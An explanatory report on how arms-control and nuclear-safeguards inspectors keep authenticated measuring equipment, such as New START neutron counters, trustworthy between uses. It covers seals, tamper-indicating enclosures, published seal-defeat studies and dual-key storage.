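# Chain of Custody for Authenticated Inspection Equipment Between Uses

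## What authentication establishes and what custody must preserve

Arms-control treaties and nuclear safeguards agreements depend on measurements, and the measuring instruments can spend months or years on the territory of the inspected state. Authentication is how inspectors gain confidence that an instrument gives true readings and has no hidden features. Chain of custody is the set of measures and records that show who had access to an item at every moment. For a measuring instrument, it is meant to keep the result of the authentication valid until the next use. The inspecting party is the state or agency that relies on the readings to judge compliance. The host is the state or operator under inspection, on whose territory the instrument stays. Under a two-country treaty, each side usually takes both roles in turn.

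Under New START, the treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, American inspectors could use neutron counters in Russia. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* (2010) listed the American equipment set, chiefly two neutron detectors, two electronic counting units and a small radioactive source for calibration. When the host declared that an object on a missile or bomber was not nuclear, a low neutron count confirmed the declaration. Inspectors could fly a set in, watch the host's experts take it partly apart, check that it still worked, lock it in a container at the airport and go home. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*), so these rules now serve only as precedent.

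When the inspectors return to that counter, what they learned from their original check still holds only if nobody has altered the counter since. The gap between visits can be very long. The two countries halted inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to a fact sheet by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit. Russia rebuffed American efforts to restart them in 2022 and suspended the treaty in February 2023. A counter left at a Russian airport before the pause would have sat there for years.

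### Two checks with different aims

The usual American definition of authentication comes from a joint task force of the Departments of Energy and Defense. Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, describe it as the process by which the inspecting party gains "appropriate confidence" that the output of a monitoring system reflects the true state of the monitored item. In practice, the inspecting party needs to establish that the design is correct, the builders followed it, the system works as designed, and nothing hidden in it would let through material that doesn't match the host's declaration.

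Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues observe in *Authentication Procedures* (2001) that cost rises faster than confidence, which can approach but never reach 100 percent. Kouzes and Fuller therefore describe a scale of five assurance levels, from 0 (unauthenticated) to 4. They treat level 1 as the minimum for any monitoring equipment and level 3 as the preferred level. Good custody can keep a device at the level it had when the inspectors released it, but cannot raise that level.

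*Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* (Brotz, 2019) defines certification as the process by which the host satisfies itself that the equipment is safe to use in its facilities and will not reveal sensitive information outside the agreement. Brotz, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, notes that both parties are looking for much the same thing, equipment that performs the agreed functions and no others.

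In nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states keep declared nuclear material out of weapons, has mostly applied the word "authentication" to data rather than to equipment. The 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* defines authentication measures as those which assure the IAEA that information is genuine and came from a particular piece of equipment. The IAEA calls a formal evaluation of equipment security a "vulnerability assessment". The distinction matters because a digital signature can show that a reading came from a given instrument and that nobody edited it afterwards, but if someone has doctored the instrument's circuit, its false readings will still carry valid signatures. Usage varies even around the IAEA. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009), a presentation by a Sandia specialist and an IAEA official,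 lists equipment authentication and data authentication as separate requirements.

### The hidden switch

The absence of hidden features is the hardest thing for authentication to establish. A hidden switch is a concealed feature that makes a device give false results when triggered and leaves it working normally otherwise. The trigger might be a time of day, an outside signal or some property of the object being measured. A host could cheat with a switch that suppresses the neutron counter's counts only when it is measuring a warhead. Similarly, the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars ran the full emission controls under test conditions and relaxed them on the road.

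The obvious precaution is to test the device again before using it, and New START provided for this with an operability check, a short test that a device works. Inspectors took two background readings with the calibration source at least three metres away, then two more with the source touching the detector. From these they calculated the detector's sensitivity:

sensitivity = (average reading with source − average background reading) ÷ (counting time × the neutron flux marked on the source)

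The counter passed if the two source readings differed by no more than 30 percent of their average and the measured sensitivity differed from the laboratory value written on the detector by no more than 15 percent of the average of those two values. A detector with a laboratory sensitivity of 100 would pass the sensitivity test with any result from about 86 to 116.

This is a sensible way to find a failing detector or damage from the host's examination, but a poor way to find a hidden switch. The host knows the procedure in advance, including the position of the source, so the switch need only be designed not to trigger under the test conditions. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, judge that authentication under New START consisted mainly of such functional testing, with little or no effort to detect tampering in the counter's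 software. That was perhaps tolerable for a device that only counted neutrons to confirm that something was not a weapon, but they expect it to fall short if a future treaty calls for measurements on warheads themselves.

Kouzes and Fuller write that functional tests reveal bad design, faulty manufacture and breakage but cannot reveal a selectively triggered feature. This is slightly too strong, because a test that happens to reproduce the trigger will activate the feature. Vavrek and colleagues use this possibility in a method that varies the test conditions at random. But they concede that a switch triggered by weapons-grade uranium or plutonium would stay off through any number of tests with an ordinary caesium source. A counter that passes every test on the second visit may therefore still have had a chip replaced since the inspectors left it.

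### Why neither party wants the other alone with the device

Both parties have good reasons to distrust each other's private access to the equipment. The host is letting a foreign instrument near its nuclear weapons, and a hidden memory or transmitter could carry away design secrets. The host therefore wants to open and examine the instrument, preferably without the inspectors seeing how. The inspecting party worries that the host could use this examination to sabotage the instrument, and Vavrek and colleagues call certification a "prime opportunity for tampering".

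MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, identify a deadlock in which each party wants the final access to the device before use. Whoever examines it last can rule out alterations by the other party, which then cannot rule out alterations made during that final examination. When the measurement involves classified items, the host gets the final access, and Kouzes and Fuller state that the inspecting party never has the last private access before such a measurement.

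Such measurements also take place behind an information barrier, a combination of hardware and procedures that withholds the raw data and shows the inspectors only a result such as a red or green light. Because the inspectors cannot check the spectrum for oddities that might reveal a doctored detector, they have to rely more on what they know about the device itself.

MacArthur and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory see two limits on the host's advantage. The host will be the inspecting party on the next visit, so it has reason not to abuse its position, and either side can veto a design it does not trust. The first limit applies between two nuclear powers that inspect each other, but not between the IAEA and a state whose plants it inspects, because the IAEA is never the host.

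As a compromise, New START let the host examine sample units in private, but not the sets that inspectors would use. Before the first use, the inspecting party handed over one unit of each model, apart from the calibration source, and the host had 30 days to study it and accept or refuse the model. The host could only partially disassemble the sets meant for inspections, using non-damaging methods, within eight hours and with the inspecting party's representatives present.

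### From design to repair

Authentication takes place in stages over the life of a measurement system, which Kouzes and Fuller divide into design, fabrication, installation and operations (including repair). Each stage gives the inspecting party a different opportunity to authenticate the system.

Design choices determine how much work the later stages take. The inspecting party must take apart and reconstruct any part it cannot fully understand, so an older, simpler processor may be a better choice than a fast one with dozens of unused functions. During fabrication, the inspecting party may watch the work, review all the software and destroy randomly chosen components to see what is inside them. It needs continuous control or oversight during installation unless it plans to authenticate the system afterwards. Once the facility is running, the inspecting party has less access. Equipment used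 intermittently may need re-authentication (repeating some or all of the original work) before each use, because the inspecting party must know that nobody has swapped the controlling software between inspections. Repairs and upgrades also raise the question of re-authentication because they add new parts.

Kouzes and Fuller give the basic rule for custody between uses. The parties need procedures to assure that systems, spares and radioactive sources left in storage between visits have remained in a protected state. If they have not, "some level of re-authentication will be required". The sources need protection because inspectors who calibrate an intact counter against a substituted source will get a wrong sensitivity, and a host that altered both the counter and the source could make the errors cancel.

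Kouzes and Fuller leave it to negotiation to define a protected state and to decide how much re-authentication a lapse demands. They do make clear that custody saves work. The first authentication is an open-ended search for anything that should not be there. According to Brotz, once analysts have successfully compared a device's firmware (the software stored in its chips) with its trusted source code, that firmware becomes a reference, and next time they need only check that the installed copy matches it bit for bit. Custody has to keep both the hardware and the software unchanged so that the inspecting party can skip most of the search.

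### Who holds the device, and when

How hard it is to maintain custody depends on where the device is kept between uses. Inspectors may bring equipment with them and take it away when they leave, as New START required for an extra, unused neutron counter. The inspecting party then has sole access to the device between visits, and it is exposed to tampering by the host only while inspectors are in the country. This arrangement is the most favourable to the inspecting party but less so to the host, which must examine the equipment again at each visit in case it has been altered.

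Under New START, inspector-owned neutron counters were normally stored in the host country, with one to three sets at each relevant point of entry, the airport where inspectors arrive. Representatives of both parties had to be present to open the store, but the host owned and guarded the building and could be alone with the locked containers for as long as the inspectors were away.

With host-supplied equipment, the host has had sole control of the device from the beginning, and the inspecting party can privately study only a duplicate. New START inspectors used the host's cameras and satellite receivers, and the two sides could agree to use the host's neutron counters as well. Brotz classifies equipment as host-provided or inspector-provided by which party last had sole control of it, regardless of who made or paid for it. A commercial instrument that the host has bought and prepared therefore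 counts as host-provided. By the same definition, a stored inspector-owned counter in effect becomes host-provided if the host has been alone with it and able to open it unnoticed, and the inspecting party should then give it the scrutiny that host-provided equipment deserves.

In nuclear safeguards, detectors and recorders are often installed permanently and may run unattended inside a plant, where the operator's staff work around them every day. Tolk and Zendel, discussing equipment that the IAEA shares with operators, require that it stay under seal and that the operator not touch it unless the IAEA is present. They also assume an adversary with the resources of a state and full access to everything outside the sealed enclosures, including signal cables. Such an adversary could falsify the measurement without touching the detector, by placing shielding or another radioactive source nearby,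 and a record of who opened the instrument would not reveal this.

### Evidence of tampering and resistance to it

An intruder needs time and tools to get through a lock or a steel cabinet, and a host with months to spare and a national laboratory has plenty of both. Custody measures therefore rely mainly on evidence of entry. NTI's *Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures* states that a seal, a device fixed to an opening to show whether anyone has used it, need not prevent access but must record it permanently and unambiguously. New START's drafters described the containers as "tamper-proof", but they still gave returning inspectors the right to examine them for signs of entry.

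Evidence of tampering protects the inspecting party only if the host can neither avoid leaving it nor erase it afterwards. Tolk and Zendel assume an adversary who can make exact counterfeits of enclosures damaged during a break-in. Vavrek and colleagues go further and assume that a host will defeat most seals, locks and passwords without detection. They chose this pessimistic premise for designing a test and give no count of seals that hosts have actually defeated. The risk of undetected tampering explains why inspectors prefer to combine measures. Kouzes and Fuller note that if a camera watches a sealed enclosure, the host must prepare two different deceptions and carry them out at the same time.

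## Sealing the device

After authenticating a device, inspectors close it in a container, seal the opening and record how the sealed container looks. When they return, they examine the container and seal, and if neither has changed, they infer that the device has not changed either. *Templating as a Chain of Custody Tool for Arms Control*, a conference paper from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, describes the seal as a "surrogate" for the item behind it.

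### Recording a baseline and comparing it later

Smartt, Corbin and Livesay (2020), in *Visually Obvious Tamper-Indicating Enclosure based on 02-Sensitivity*, write that an enclosure needs an integrity element, which shows damage, and an identity element, which shows that it is the original. Without an identity element, a host could replace a damaged enclosure with a perfect copy. The baseline record that inspectors make at the start has to cover both elements.

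Before packing the device, inspectors record the serial numbers of the device and its main parts, photograph them, and check the empty container for existing scratches and dents. They put the device inside, close the lid and thread the seal's wire through the hasp, so that anyone opening the lid must first cut the wire or open the seal. Then they photograph the closed seal and record its number and position, the date, and the name of the person who applied it.

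A serial number on its own is weak evidence of identity, because someone who can copy a seal can also copy its number. Designers therefore prefer marks that arise by chance. Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), a set of training slides, lists several that the IAEA and others use. The ordinary metal seal has random scratches on its inside surface. Reflective particle tags hold flakes of hematite, an iron mineral, in clear acrylic, and the flakes glitter in a pattern that is extremely hard to duplicate. The Cobra seal is a loop of optical fibres. When the inspector closes it, a blade cuts some of the strands, and the inspector photographs the pattern of light that comes through the rest.

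When the inspectors return, they take the same pictures again. *Analog Video Authentication and Seal Verification Equipment Development* (2012) describes a reader that American laboratories built for this purpose and demonstrated in a field trial. The reader photographs Cobra seals, particle tags and adhesive seals, and the inspector switches rapidly between the "before" and "after" images so that any difference stands out.

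Photographs cover only the surfaces in front of the camera. The PNNL paper argues that a signature of the item and container together is stronger than one of the seal alone. *The Use of Modal Testing within Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement Verification* (White, Daborn and colleagues, 2014) describes a test of one such signature at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE). When struck, a solid object vibrates at characteristic frequencies that depend on its mass, its stiffness and the state of its joints. The AWE team struck metal containers of about a cubic metre with a calibrated hammer at eight marked points and recorded the vibrations up to 1,000 hertz. One operator needed about ten minutes per container. Software then compared the 72 spectra with an earlier set and scored the match in shape and in amplitude, each from 0 to 1.

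Deciding how low a score had to be to indicate a change was difficult. Repeating the test on an untouched container gave scores of 0.95 for shape and 0.96 for amplitude, so the team treated anything higher as no detectable change. They classed scores below 0.93 for shape and 0.94 for amplitude as a major change. They classed scores between these limits as minor changes, which might come from the operator rather than the container.

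| What happened between the two tests | Shape | Amplitude | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | 0.96 | Baseline |
| Nothing, but a different engineer set up the test | 0.94 | 0.95 | Minor |
| Container moved, then put back | 0.95 | 0.96 | Minor |
| Bolts loosened and retightened to specification | 0.94 | 0.95 | Minor |
| Holes cut and patched | 0.91 | 0.93 | Major |
| Weight placed inside | 0.90 | 0.93 | Major |
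| Some internal fittings removed | 0.95 | 0.97 | None detectable |
| Another container of the same design substituted | 0.78 | 0.79 | Major |

The method identifies containers well, since even those of the same design sounded quite different, but it shows less reliably whether someone has opened one. Loosening and retightening bolts produced the same scores as a change of engineer, although an expert comparing individual spectra by eye could tell when the team had removed and refitted the access door. Neither the software nor the expert detected the removal of some of the internal fittings. Replacing one chip in a neutron counter would change the mass and stiffness far less than that, so a vibration signature can support a judgement about the container but hardly one about its electronics. The team had not yet tested the effect of temperature, which would matter for a container stored through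 a winter.

White and colleagues add that the parties would have to authenticate and certify the vibration equipment itself. The same applies to any electronic seal reader. If the reader stays with the host between visits, the inspectors have the same problem with it that they had with the neutron counter. They avoid this by taking the reader home, or at least by keeping the baseline records out of the host's reach.

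### A seal on the lid and a hole in the side

A seal can reveal tampering only at the opening it secures. If someone gets in through an unsealed back panel, the seal's wire, cap and identifying marks stay as they were. The inspectors can then verify the seal correctly and still wrongly conclude that no one has opened the device.

*Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) found that researchers had paid more attention to seals than to tamper-indicating enclosures, containers whose whole surface or interior shows evidence of entry, though both matter equally. The Sandia slides make the same criticism, describing the containment as "as important as the seal that closes it." They mention a single approved design for the IAEA's instrument cabinets, with specified coatings, surface finishes and welds.

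An inspecting party can usually choose the container for its own instrument, which makes the instrument easier to protect than a plant's casks and drums. Those belong to the operator, who may refuse to let inspectors paint or modify them and may have bought a standard model with an unsuitable surface. A portable case is also easier to check, because inspectors can turn it over and look at all of it, while they often cannot see the back or underside of a large cabinet against a wall.

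### How enclosures show entry

Many enclosures reveal tampering through a surface that is hard to restore. Anodizing an aluminium box grows an oxide layer that differs in texture and crystal structure from the metal beneath, which a cut exposes. The IAEA uses anodized housings for surveillance cameras and some electronic seals, and it paints its equipment cabinets with a powder process that makes repairs easier to see. Other coatings fluoresce under ultraviolet light, which makes disturbed patches visible. All these surfaces need careful examination, and larger boxes have more surface to examine.

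Embedded particles work on the same principle at a smaller scale. Anyone who penetrates a plastic body containing hematite flakes shifts the flakes and cannot return each one to its original angle. Smartt and Gastelum consider this practical for the body of a seal but not for a wall or even a large cabinet panel, because the reader has to resolve individual flakes. Swirled plastics have similarly unique patterns. Inspectors can wrap awkwardly shaped items in several layers of printed film, shrink the layers with heat and photograph the overlapping patterns. The wrap is easy to apply, but the Sandia slides describe it as not very durable.

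Glass or ceramic seal bodies break into fragments when someone tries to cut them, and the fragments are hard to reassemble without a trace. The material must still withstand ordinary handling. In *Current Research on Containment Technologies for Verification Activities*, Smartt, Krementz and Kuhn (2014) describe the Ceramic Seal, a prototype intended to combine these properties. It is about 25 millimetres high and has a body of almost pure alumina.

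Optical fibres can cover much larger areas. The manufacturer runs them through the walls of the enclosure, and a cut in a fibre stops light from passing through it. In a powered version, electronics monitor the light continuously. In a passive one, the inspector shines a light through the fibres on each visit. *A Passive Tamper Indicating Enclosure*, a paper from a collaboration between PNNL and AWE on passive fibre enclosures, lists authenticated monitoring equipment among the things they could hold. Anheier, Benz and colleagues (2015), in *Fiber Optic Tamper Indicating Enclosure (TIE)*, describe a later PNNL design meant specifically for inspectors' equipment left in a host facility. They had to make the enclosure itself easy to authenticate, because a host might otherwise alter or replace it.

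Conductive layers use electric current to detect tampering, much as optical fibres use light. The Ceramic Seal has conducting tracks inside its body, and its electronics log an event if someone breaks them. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed a conductive fabric, the Whole Container Seal, that can wrap an item of any shape, including the sides that inspectors cannot see. Small sensors across the fabric measure the resistance between them and build a map from the readings. In one test on a sheet about 30 centimetres square, the resistance between two sensors rose from 5.29 to 5.42 ohms during a cut, then rose sharply when the sheet came apart. The initial rise was only about 2.5 percent, and temperature also shifts the readings slightly, so each sensor has a reference resistor for calibration.

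Some enclosures have sensors that monitor the space inside. A light sensor in a permanently dark box will respond when the box is opened, and so will a pressure sensor if the box normally holds a different pressure from the room. But the interior returns to normal once someone closes the box again, so Smartt and Gastelum require either conditions that nobody can re-establish or a log that nobody can erase. The sensor must also respond to the kind of entry that matters; a pressure sensor, for example, is useless in a box that was never airtight.

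Finally, inspectors can check an ordinary metal container for tampering with an eddy-current probe. The probe induces small currents that depend on the metal's conductivity and magnetic properties, which vary from place to place, especially along the welds. Drilling, plugging or rewelding changes the pattern of currents. The technique suits containers that the inspectors do not own because it adds nothing to them. But it works only on conducting materials, requires a baseline reading of the same container, and depends on the host allowing the instrument into the building.

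### Batteries, scratches and long absences

The passive types (coatings, particles, brittle bodies) need no power and can stay in place indefinitely, but nobody learns of any tampering until the next visit. Powered types can record when an entry took place and sometimes report it at once. Schanfein, Denslow and Larimer (2018), in *Active Tamper Detection for Secure Enclosures*, consider passive evidence acceptable for a cabinet inside an organisation's own buildings but more problematic for the IAEA, which leaves cabinets all over the world. They discuss enclosures that detect tampering, record it and, where practical, report it remotely.

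Battery life seriously limits the use of electronic seals on stored devices. The Sandia slides list a battery life of three years for one of the IAEA's electronic seals and four to five years for another. A seal with a three-year battery, closed just before the pandemic, would have run out of power during the interruption in New START inspections, and returning inspectors would have found an incomplete log. The Ceramic Seal's designers expected it to last 12 years under stressed conditions, long enough to cover such a gap. But because it contains a processor and memory, the host has to certify it just as it certifies the counter. The plants that the IAEA inspects use both kinds of seal, and powered seals and cameras matter more there.

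Passive surfaces wear as people bump into boxes, stack them and drag them across floors. Smartt and Gastelum warn that normal operations in a nuclear plant may scratch or break an enclosure. In *R&D 100 Winners protecting nuclear materials* (Rock-Torcivia, 2025), Heidi Smartt, an electrical engineer at Sandia, says inspectors can have a hard time telling a normal scratch on anodized aluminium from a sign of tampering. A locked store should cause less wear than a plant, but the container still has to get there and back. In AWE's vibration tests, moving a container similarly changed the low end of its spectrum even though nobody had opened it.

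If inspectors treat every scratch as a possible entry, they will needlessly repeat expensive authentication work, and the host will face accusations of tampering over marks made by a forklift. If they get used to scratches, a host can exploit their tolerance to hide a real entry. Recording every mark at the start reduces the problem, because inspectors then only have to explain new ones. How they should respond to a new mark that nobody can explain is partly a question for the treaty.

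### The IAEA's Field Verifiable Passive Seal

The IAEA has the most practical experience with seals. It reports verifying 27,900 of them in 2021, on nuclear material, important plant equipment and its own instruments. It verified more than 24,000 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). At this volume, a few extra minutes per seal add up to a lot of inspectors' time.

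Since the 1960s, inspectors have relied mainly on a copper and brass seal about the size of a coin. Wagman's *Small device, big effect* explains how it works. The inspector passes a multistranded wire around or through the item, brings the ends into the seal's metal base and snaps on a cap. The cap and base have unique markings on their inside surfaces. On return, the inspector examines the wire and the enclosure, cuts the wire and takes the seal to IAEA headquarters in Vienna, where staff open it and compare the markings with the earlier record.

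The metal costs about a dollar and the seal withstands extreme conditions, but examining returned seals is labour-intensive. Smartt told the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International that the IAEA uses around 18,000 seals a year, and that about two members of staff examine the returned ones, feeling and studying each for anything worrying in its appearance. She called this judgement relatively subjective. If the seals are mostly metal and each person works 220 days a year, each examines about 40 seals a day, or one every 12 minutes or so.

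The delay is a particular problem when the seal protects a measuring device. The inspector cuts the wire and takes readings, but the seal must be posted or carried to Vienna before the laboratory can confirm that it was the original. If the laboratory finds a problem, the readings are in doubt, and by then the inspector has left the country.

The replacement, the Field Verifiable Passive Seal, lets inspectors check it on the spot. It is made of aluminium and polycarbonate and needs no tools, maintenance or battery. Its parts have unique patterns etched into their surfaces. When attaching a seal, the inspector takes three reference photographs with a handheld reader, which has a special lens and light, and enters details of the location. The reader sends the photographs and details to headquarters. It also automatically records who attached the seal, when and where, which inspectors used to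 write down by hand. On the next visit, the inspector photographs the seal again and compares the new pictures with the old.

This improves the comparison and the paperwork as well as the speed, because the identity check no longer depends on sending the seal to Vienna and the host has no access to the reference pictures. The IAEA showed the seal to delegates in September 2022, when it was in pilot use, and planned to expand its use from 2023 until it had replaced all the copper and brass seals. Wagman reports that the developers exposed prototypes to field conditions and extreme situations. Neither account gives results from attempts to defeat the seal, so outsiders still don't know how much harder it is to counterfeit than its predecessor. Like the old seal, it is a loop seal and will not detect a hole in the side of the cabinet.

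### Materials that change colour

Sandia has taken another approach to the subjectivity problem, using materials that discolour when damaged. Smartt's team first tried tiny capsules of transition metals, which proved difficult to make. The version that worked uses L-DOPA, which reacts with oxygen to form melanin, the brown pigment in skin and hair. The makers soak water-absorbing beads in an L-DOPA solution, mix them into silicone, which oxygen passes through easily, and enclose the silicone in epoxy, which keeps the air out. They have to do this in an oxygen-free chamber. If someone drills through the epoxy, air turns the material around the hole from pale yellow to dark brown, and the stain spreads. Returning the enclosure to an oxygen-free atmosphere does not reverse the reaction.

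In the test that Smartt, Corbin and Livesay photographed, the colour developed over about 22 hours. This delay does not matter to an inspector who returns after months, so the method suits stored equipment better than equipment that inspectors check every day. Ground and mixed beads of several colours also supply the identity element, because a forger would have to reproduce the position of every red, blue and green speckle.

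By early 2024 the team had made loop seals the same size as the IAEA's metal ones, as well as whole enclosures. Sandia Lab News' *Bruised and bleeding* (2024) reports tests on dozens of the seals at temperatures from −30 to 66 °C and under strong ultraviolet light equivalent to up to three years of aging. Heat was a concern because oxygen diffuses faster through warm epoxy and might turn an untouched seal brown. In November 2025 the project won an R&D 100 award, an annual prize for new technologies, and the team hoped to license it to a local company the following autumn. The team worked from the IAEA's published requirements for passive loop seals, but the IAEA is not a customer.

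In the project's 2021 final report, *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures with Visually Obvious Tamper Response*, Smartt, Benin and colleagues describe a custom-made enclosure and a coating that inspectors could spray or paint onto existing surfaces. The coating would help with containers belonging to the host.

An inspector can largely tell from the colour change whether something has breached the casing, but not why. A crack from a dropped crate lets in air just as a drill hole does, and a single puncture can eventually darken the entire enclosure, so an inspector who arrives a year later may be unable to see where the damage began. Scratches that don't reach the silicone should not change the colour, so the material should produce fewer doubtful cases than anodized aluminium, though those that remain could be harder to resolve.

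### How far inspectors can trust a seal

All of this assumes that a host cannot get past the seal and leave it looking untouched. Roger Johnston's vulnerability assessment team, first at Los Alamos and later at Argonne National Laboratory, tested that assumption over many years. Johnston (2001), in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, judged most existing seals highly vulnerable to simple and rapid attacks, and found few designed for disarmament. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, reported that the team had quickly defeated every seal it tested, using low-tech methods available to almost anyone.

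*Chirping Tag and Seal* (Warner and Johnston, 2010) gives the fullest figures on defeating seals, covering 244 designs. Defeating a seal means opening it and resealing it, with the original or a counterfeit, without detection. Tearing a seal off does not count, because the next inspector would notice. One person using low-tech methods needed a median of 43 seconds and a mean of 1.4 minutes to defeat a seal. More than half of the designs were in use for critical applications, and 19 percent played some part in nuclear safeguards.

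More expensive seals took only slightly longer to defeat. The designs varied in cost by a factor of 10,000, but across 393 attacks the correlation between a seal's price and the time it took to defeat was only 0.10, so price accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in defeat time. On the fitted line, an extra 100 dollars corresponded to 27 more seconds. The correlation between defeat time and technical sophistication was also weak, at 0.19.

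The 43 seconds cover the attack itself but not the time spent devising it. The sample mixes many kinds of commercial and government seals, and the median for the 19 percent with a safeguards role might be higher or lower. The work predates the IAEA's new seal. Most importantly, whether an attack goes undetected depends on how closely someone inspects the seal afterwards, so the results reflect the inspection as much as the seal.

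The team found a way past every design in the 2002 assessment. For a device in storage, that matters more than how quickly they did it, unless a camera or a guard from the other side limits the time available. The result supports the pessimistic premise of Vavrek and colleagues, although a state that tries the same under a treaty runs a political risk that a laboratory team does not.

Johnston's team held that most attacks on seals have simple and inexpensive countermeasures, provided that the people who install and inspect the seals understand their weaknesses, look for the likely attacks and have hands-on training. The 2002 report found that small changes to a seal or its use could dramatically improve its effectiveness, but that users almost never made them. An inspecting party can act on this advice without negotiation by training its inspectors on sample seals that its own specialists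 have opened and reclosed.

The team also proposed a different kind of seal. An ordinary seal stores evidence of tampering until someone inspects it, which gives the intruder time to remove that evidence. Warner and Johnston's "anti-evidence" seals start with a secret whose presence shows that nobody has opened them, and erase it at the first sign of entry. To hide the entry, the intruder would have to recreate the secret. In a related monitor for lorries, the device sends a regular "all OK" signal that only the owner can predict. Over 193 hours of trials it sent 697,197 signals, of which one went missing and none was wrong, and it detected all 36 intrusions. The inventors ran these trials themselves and acknowledged that nobody independent had assessed the designs. They listed battery life and the choice of sensors among the unresolved problems.

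Other developers have since brought critics in earlier. A vulnerability review team worked with the designers of the Ceramic Seal on several versions, including changes to how it grips its wire, and the laboratories planned field tests for 2015 and 2016. PNNL changed its fibre enclosure after exercises and consultations with experts. Sandia tested the colour-changing seals against heat, cold and ultraviolet light. Such tests are necessary, but they measure durability, not resistance to a skilled opponent. The equivalent of Johnston's 244-seal assessment for this newer generation would be published results from an independent team that tried to defeat the devices.

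The remaining option is to combine measures. Bartberger's *Passive tamper-indicating secure container* described a version at Sandia in 1993, with an aluminium container inside a transparent plastic one and layers in each that inspectors could match to a recorded fingerprint. White and colleagues recommend using several technologies together so that one failure does not defeat the whole system. A second measure also helps when a result falls in their grey zone of minor changes, because an intact seal gives inspectors more reason to trust a container with a doubtful vibration score.

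A second layer adds more protection if the two layers fail for different reasons. Suppose inspectors would notice tampering with the seal half the time and tampering with the enclosure half the time. If the two chances are independent, a host that must get past both goes unnoticed only a quarter of the time. The gain is smaller if one hurried inspector checks both with the same camera in bad light, because the same conditions could hide both kinds of tampering. Examining the enclosure on site and sending the seal to a laboratory at home makes the two checks more independent.

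## Storing equipment in the host country under two keys

Under the treaties between Washington and Moscow, the parties usually stored sealed containers in the host country between inspections, at the point of entry, in a locked room that neither party could lawfully open alone. This arrangement, called dual-key storage, dates from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

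### From the INF Treaty to New START

INF inspectors could bring tape measures, portable scales, cameras and radiation detectors, although only the host could operate the cameras. Each time equipment entered the country, the host's escorts examined it at the point of entry while the inspectors watched. Both sides had to be satisfied that the equipment could do nothing beyond what the inspections required, and the host could impound anything that failed the examination. The treaty's inspection protocol required equipment that stayed in the country to be kept in tamper-proof containers inside a secure facility, with a "dual key" system that allowed entry only when both parties were present.

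Sandia National Laboratories reports in *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) that its engineers designed the first generation of US neutron counters for treaty inspections in the late 1980s. The counters were meant to distinguish the intermediate-range missiles that the INF Treaty banned from the longer-range ones that it allowed. Inspectors later took the same measurements under START and New START for a different purpose.

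Inspectors could in principle have flown their equipment home after every visit, but the host would then have had to examine it again each time. This would have been awkward under START, the 1991 treaty that cut both countries' long-range nuclear forces. A START team could arrive on 16 hours' notice and had to name the site it wanted to see within 48 hours of landing. The US State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*, an annex to START's inspection protocol, gave the host up to five days to examine newly delivered neutron counters. That was too long for a short-notice inspection, so the host examined the equipment once and the parties relied on storage to keep the result valid.

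The US State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* sets out START's rule for dual-key storage, though it doesn't use that phrase. Each party had the right to store equipment at the other's points of entry, in a secure structure or room that could be accessed only with representatives of both parties. The inspecting party could also use containers with its own locks and seals. Two-party access applied to equipment the host had impounded as well, so the host's technicians did not have sole access to a suspect instrument before the inspection team flew home.

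Under the US State Department's *Procedures for Delivering and Examining Equipment and Supplies Transported by Inspection Airplanes*, the host examined the bulkier cargo that START's permanent monitoring teams flew in, and the inspecting party repacked it at the airport after the examination. Each side then applied its own seals, which the head of the monitoring team and one of the host's escorts examined together at the monitored facility. The monitors could also watch the cargo wherever it changed vehicles. The inspecting party's seals guarded against alterations by the host on the road, and the host's seals guarded against additions by the monitors after the examination.

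New START entered into force on 5 February 2011 for ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018), and the parties later extended it by five years. Part Three, paragraph 6, of its *Annex on Inspection Activities* set the storage conditions for inspection equipment. The host could provide containers for use inside a secure structure or room, and the inspecting party secured the containers with its own locks and seals. Nobody could access the equipment unless representatives of both parties were present.

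Under START the inspecting party supplied the container, whereas New START's general rule was that the host did. The difference hardly matters for tape measures and flashlights, but it does for a neutron counter, because a host that builds the container can include a second opening that leaves the seal intact. New START kept the START arrangement for inspectors' own neutron counters, requiring the inspecting party to provide tamper-proof containers for them.

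### What two keys achieve and what they leave open

Two-party access keeps each side from being alone with the equipment. The host's technicians are not allowed to handle the counter without an inspector present, which protects the inspecting party's authentication. The arrangement also protects the host's certification, because an inspector with private access could replace the counter that the host has examined and found free of hidden transmitters.

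The rule also makes evidence easier to interpret. A damaged seal in a working plant may mean that a cleaner bumped into a cabinet. But when nobody may enter the storage room without a witness from the other side, both parties know of every lawful opening, and the host can hardly blame a cut seal on routine work. To tamper with the equipment, the host has to break the access rule as well as the seal.

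The weakness of two-key storage is that the host controls the building. The inspecting party's key controls one door, while the host controls the walls, floor, hinges, alarm and guards. The host may also have months in which to copy a lock, or to open a wall and close it again.

Paragraph 6 did little to narrow this gap. It did not define a secure room. It gave the inspecting party no camera, alarm or guard inside, and no right to look at the seals between inspections. It also made no exception for a fire or a burst pipe, when the host's staff would have to go in alone. Once the host's staff are inside, only the container and its seals protect the counter, and Johnston's team found most seals easy to defeat.

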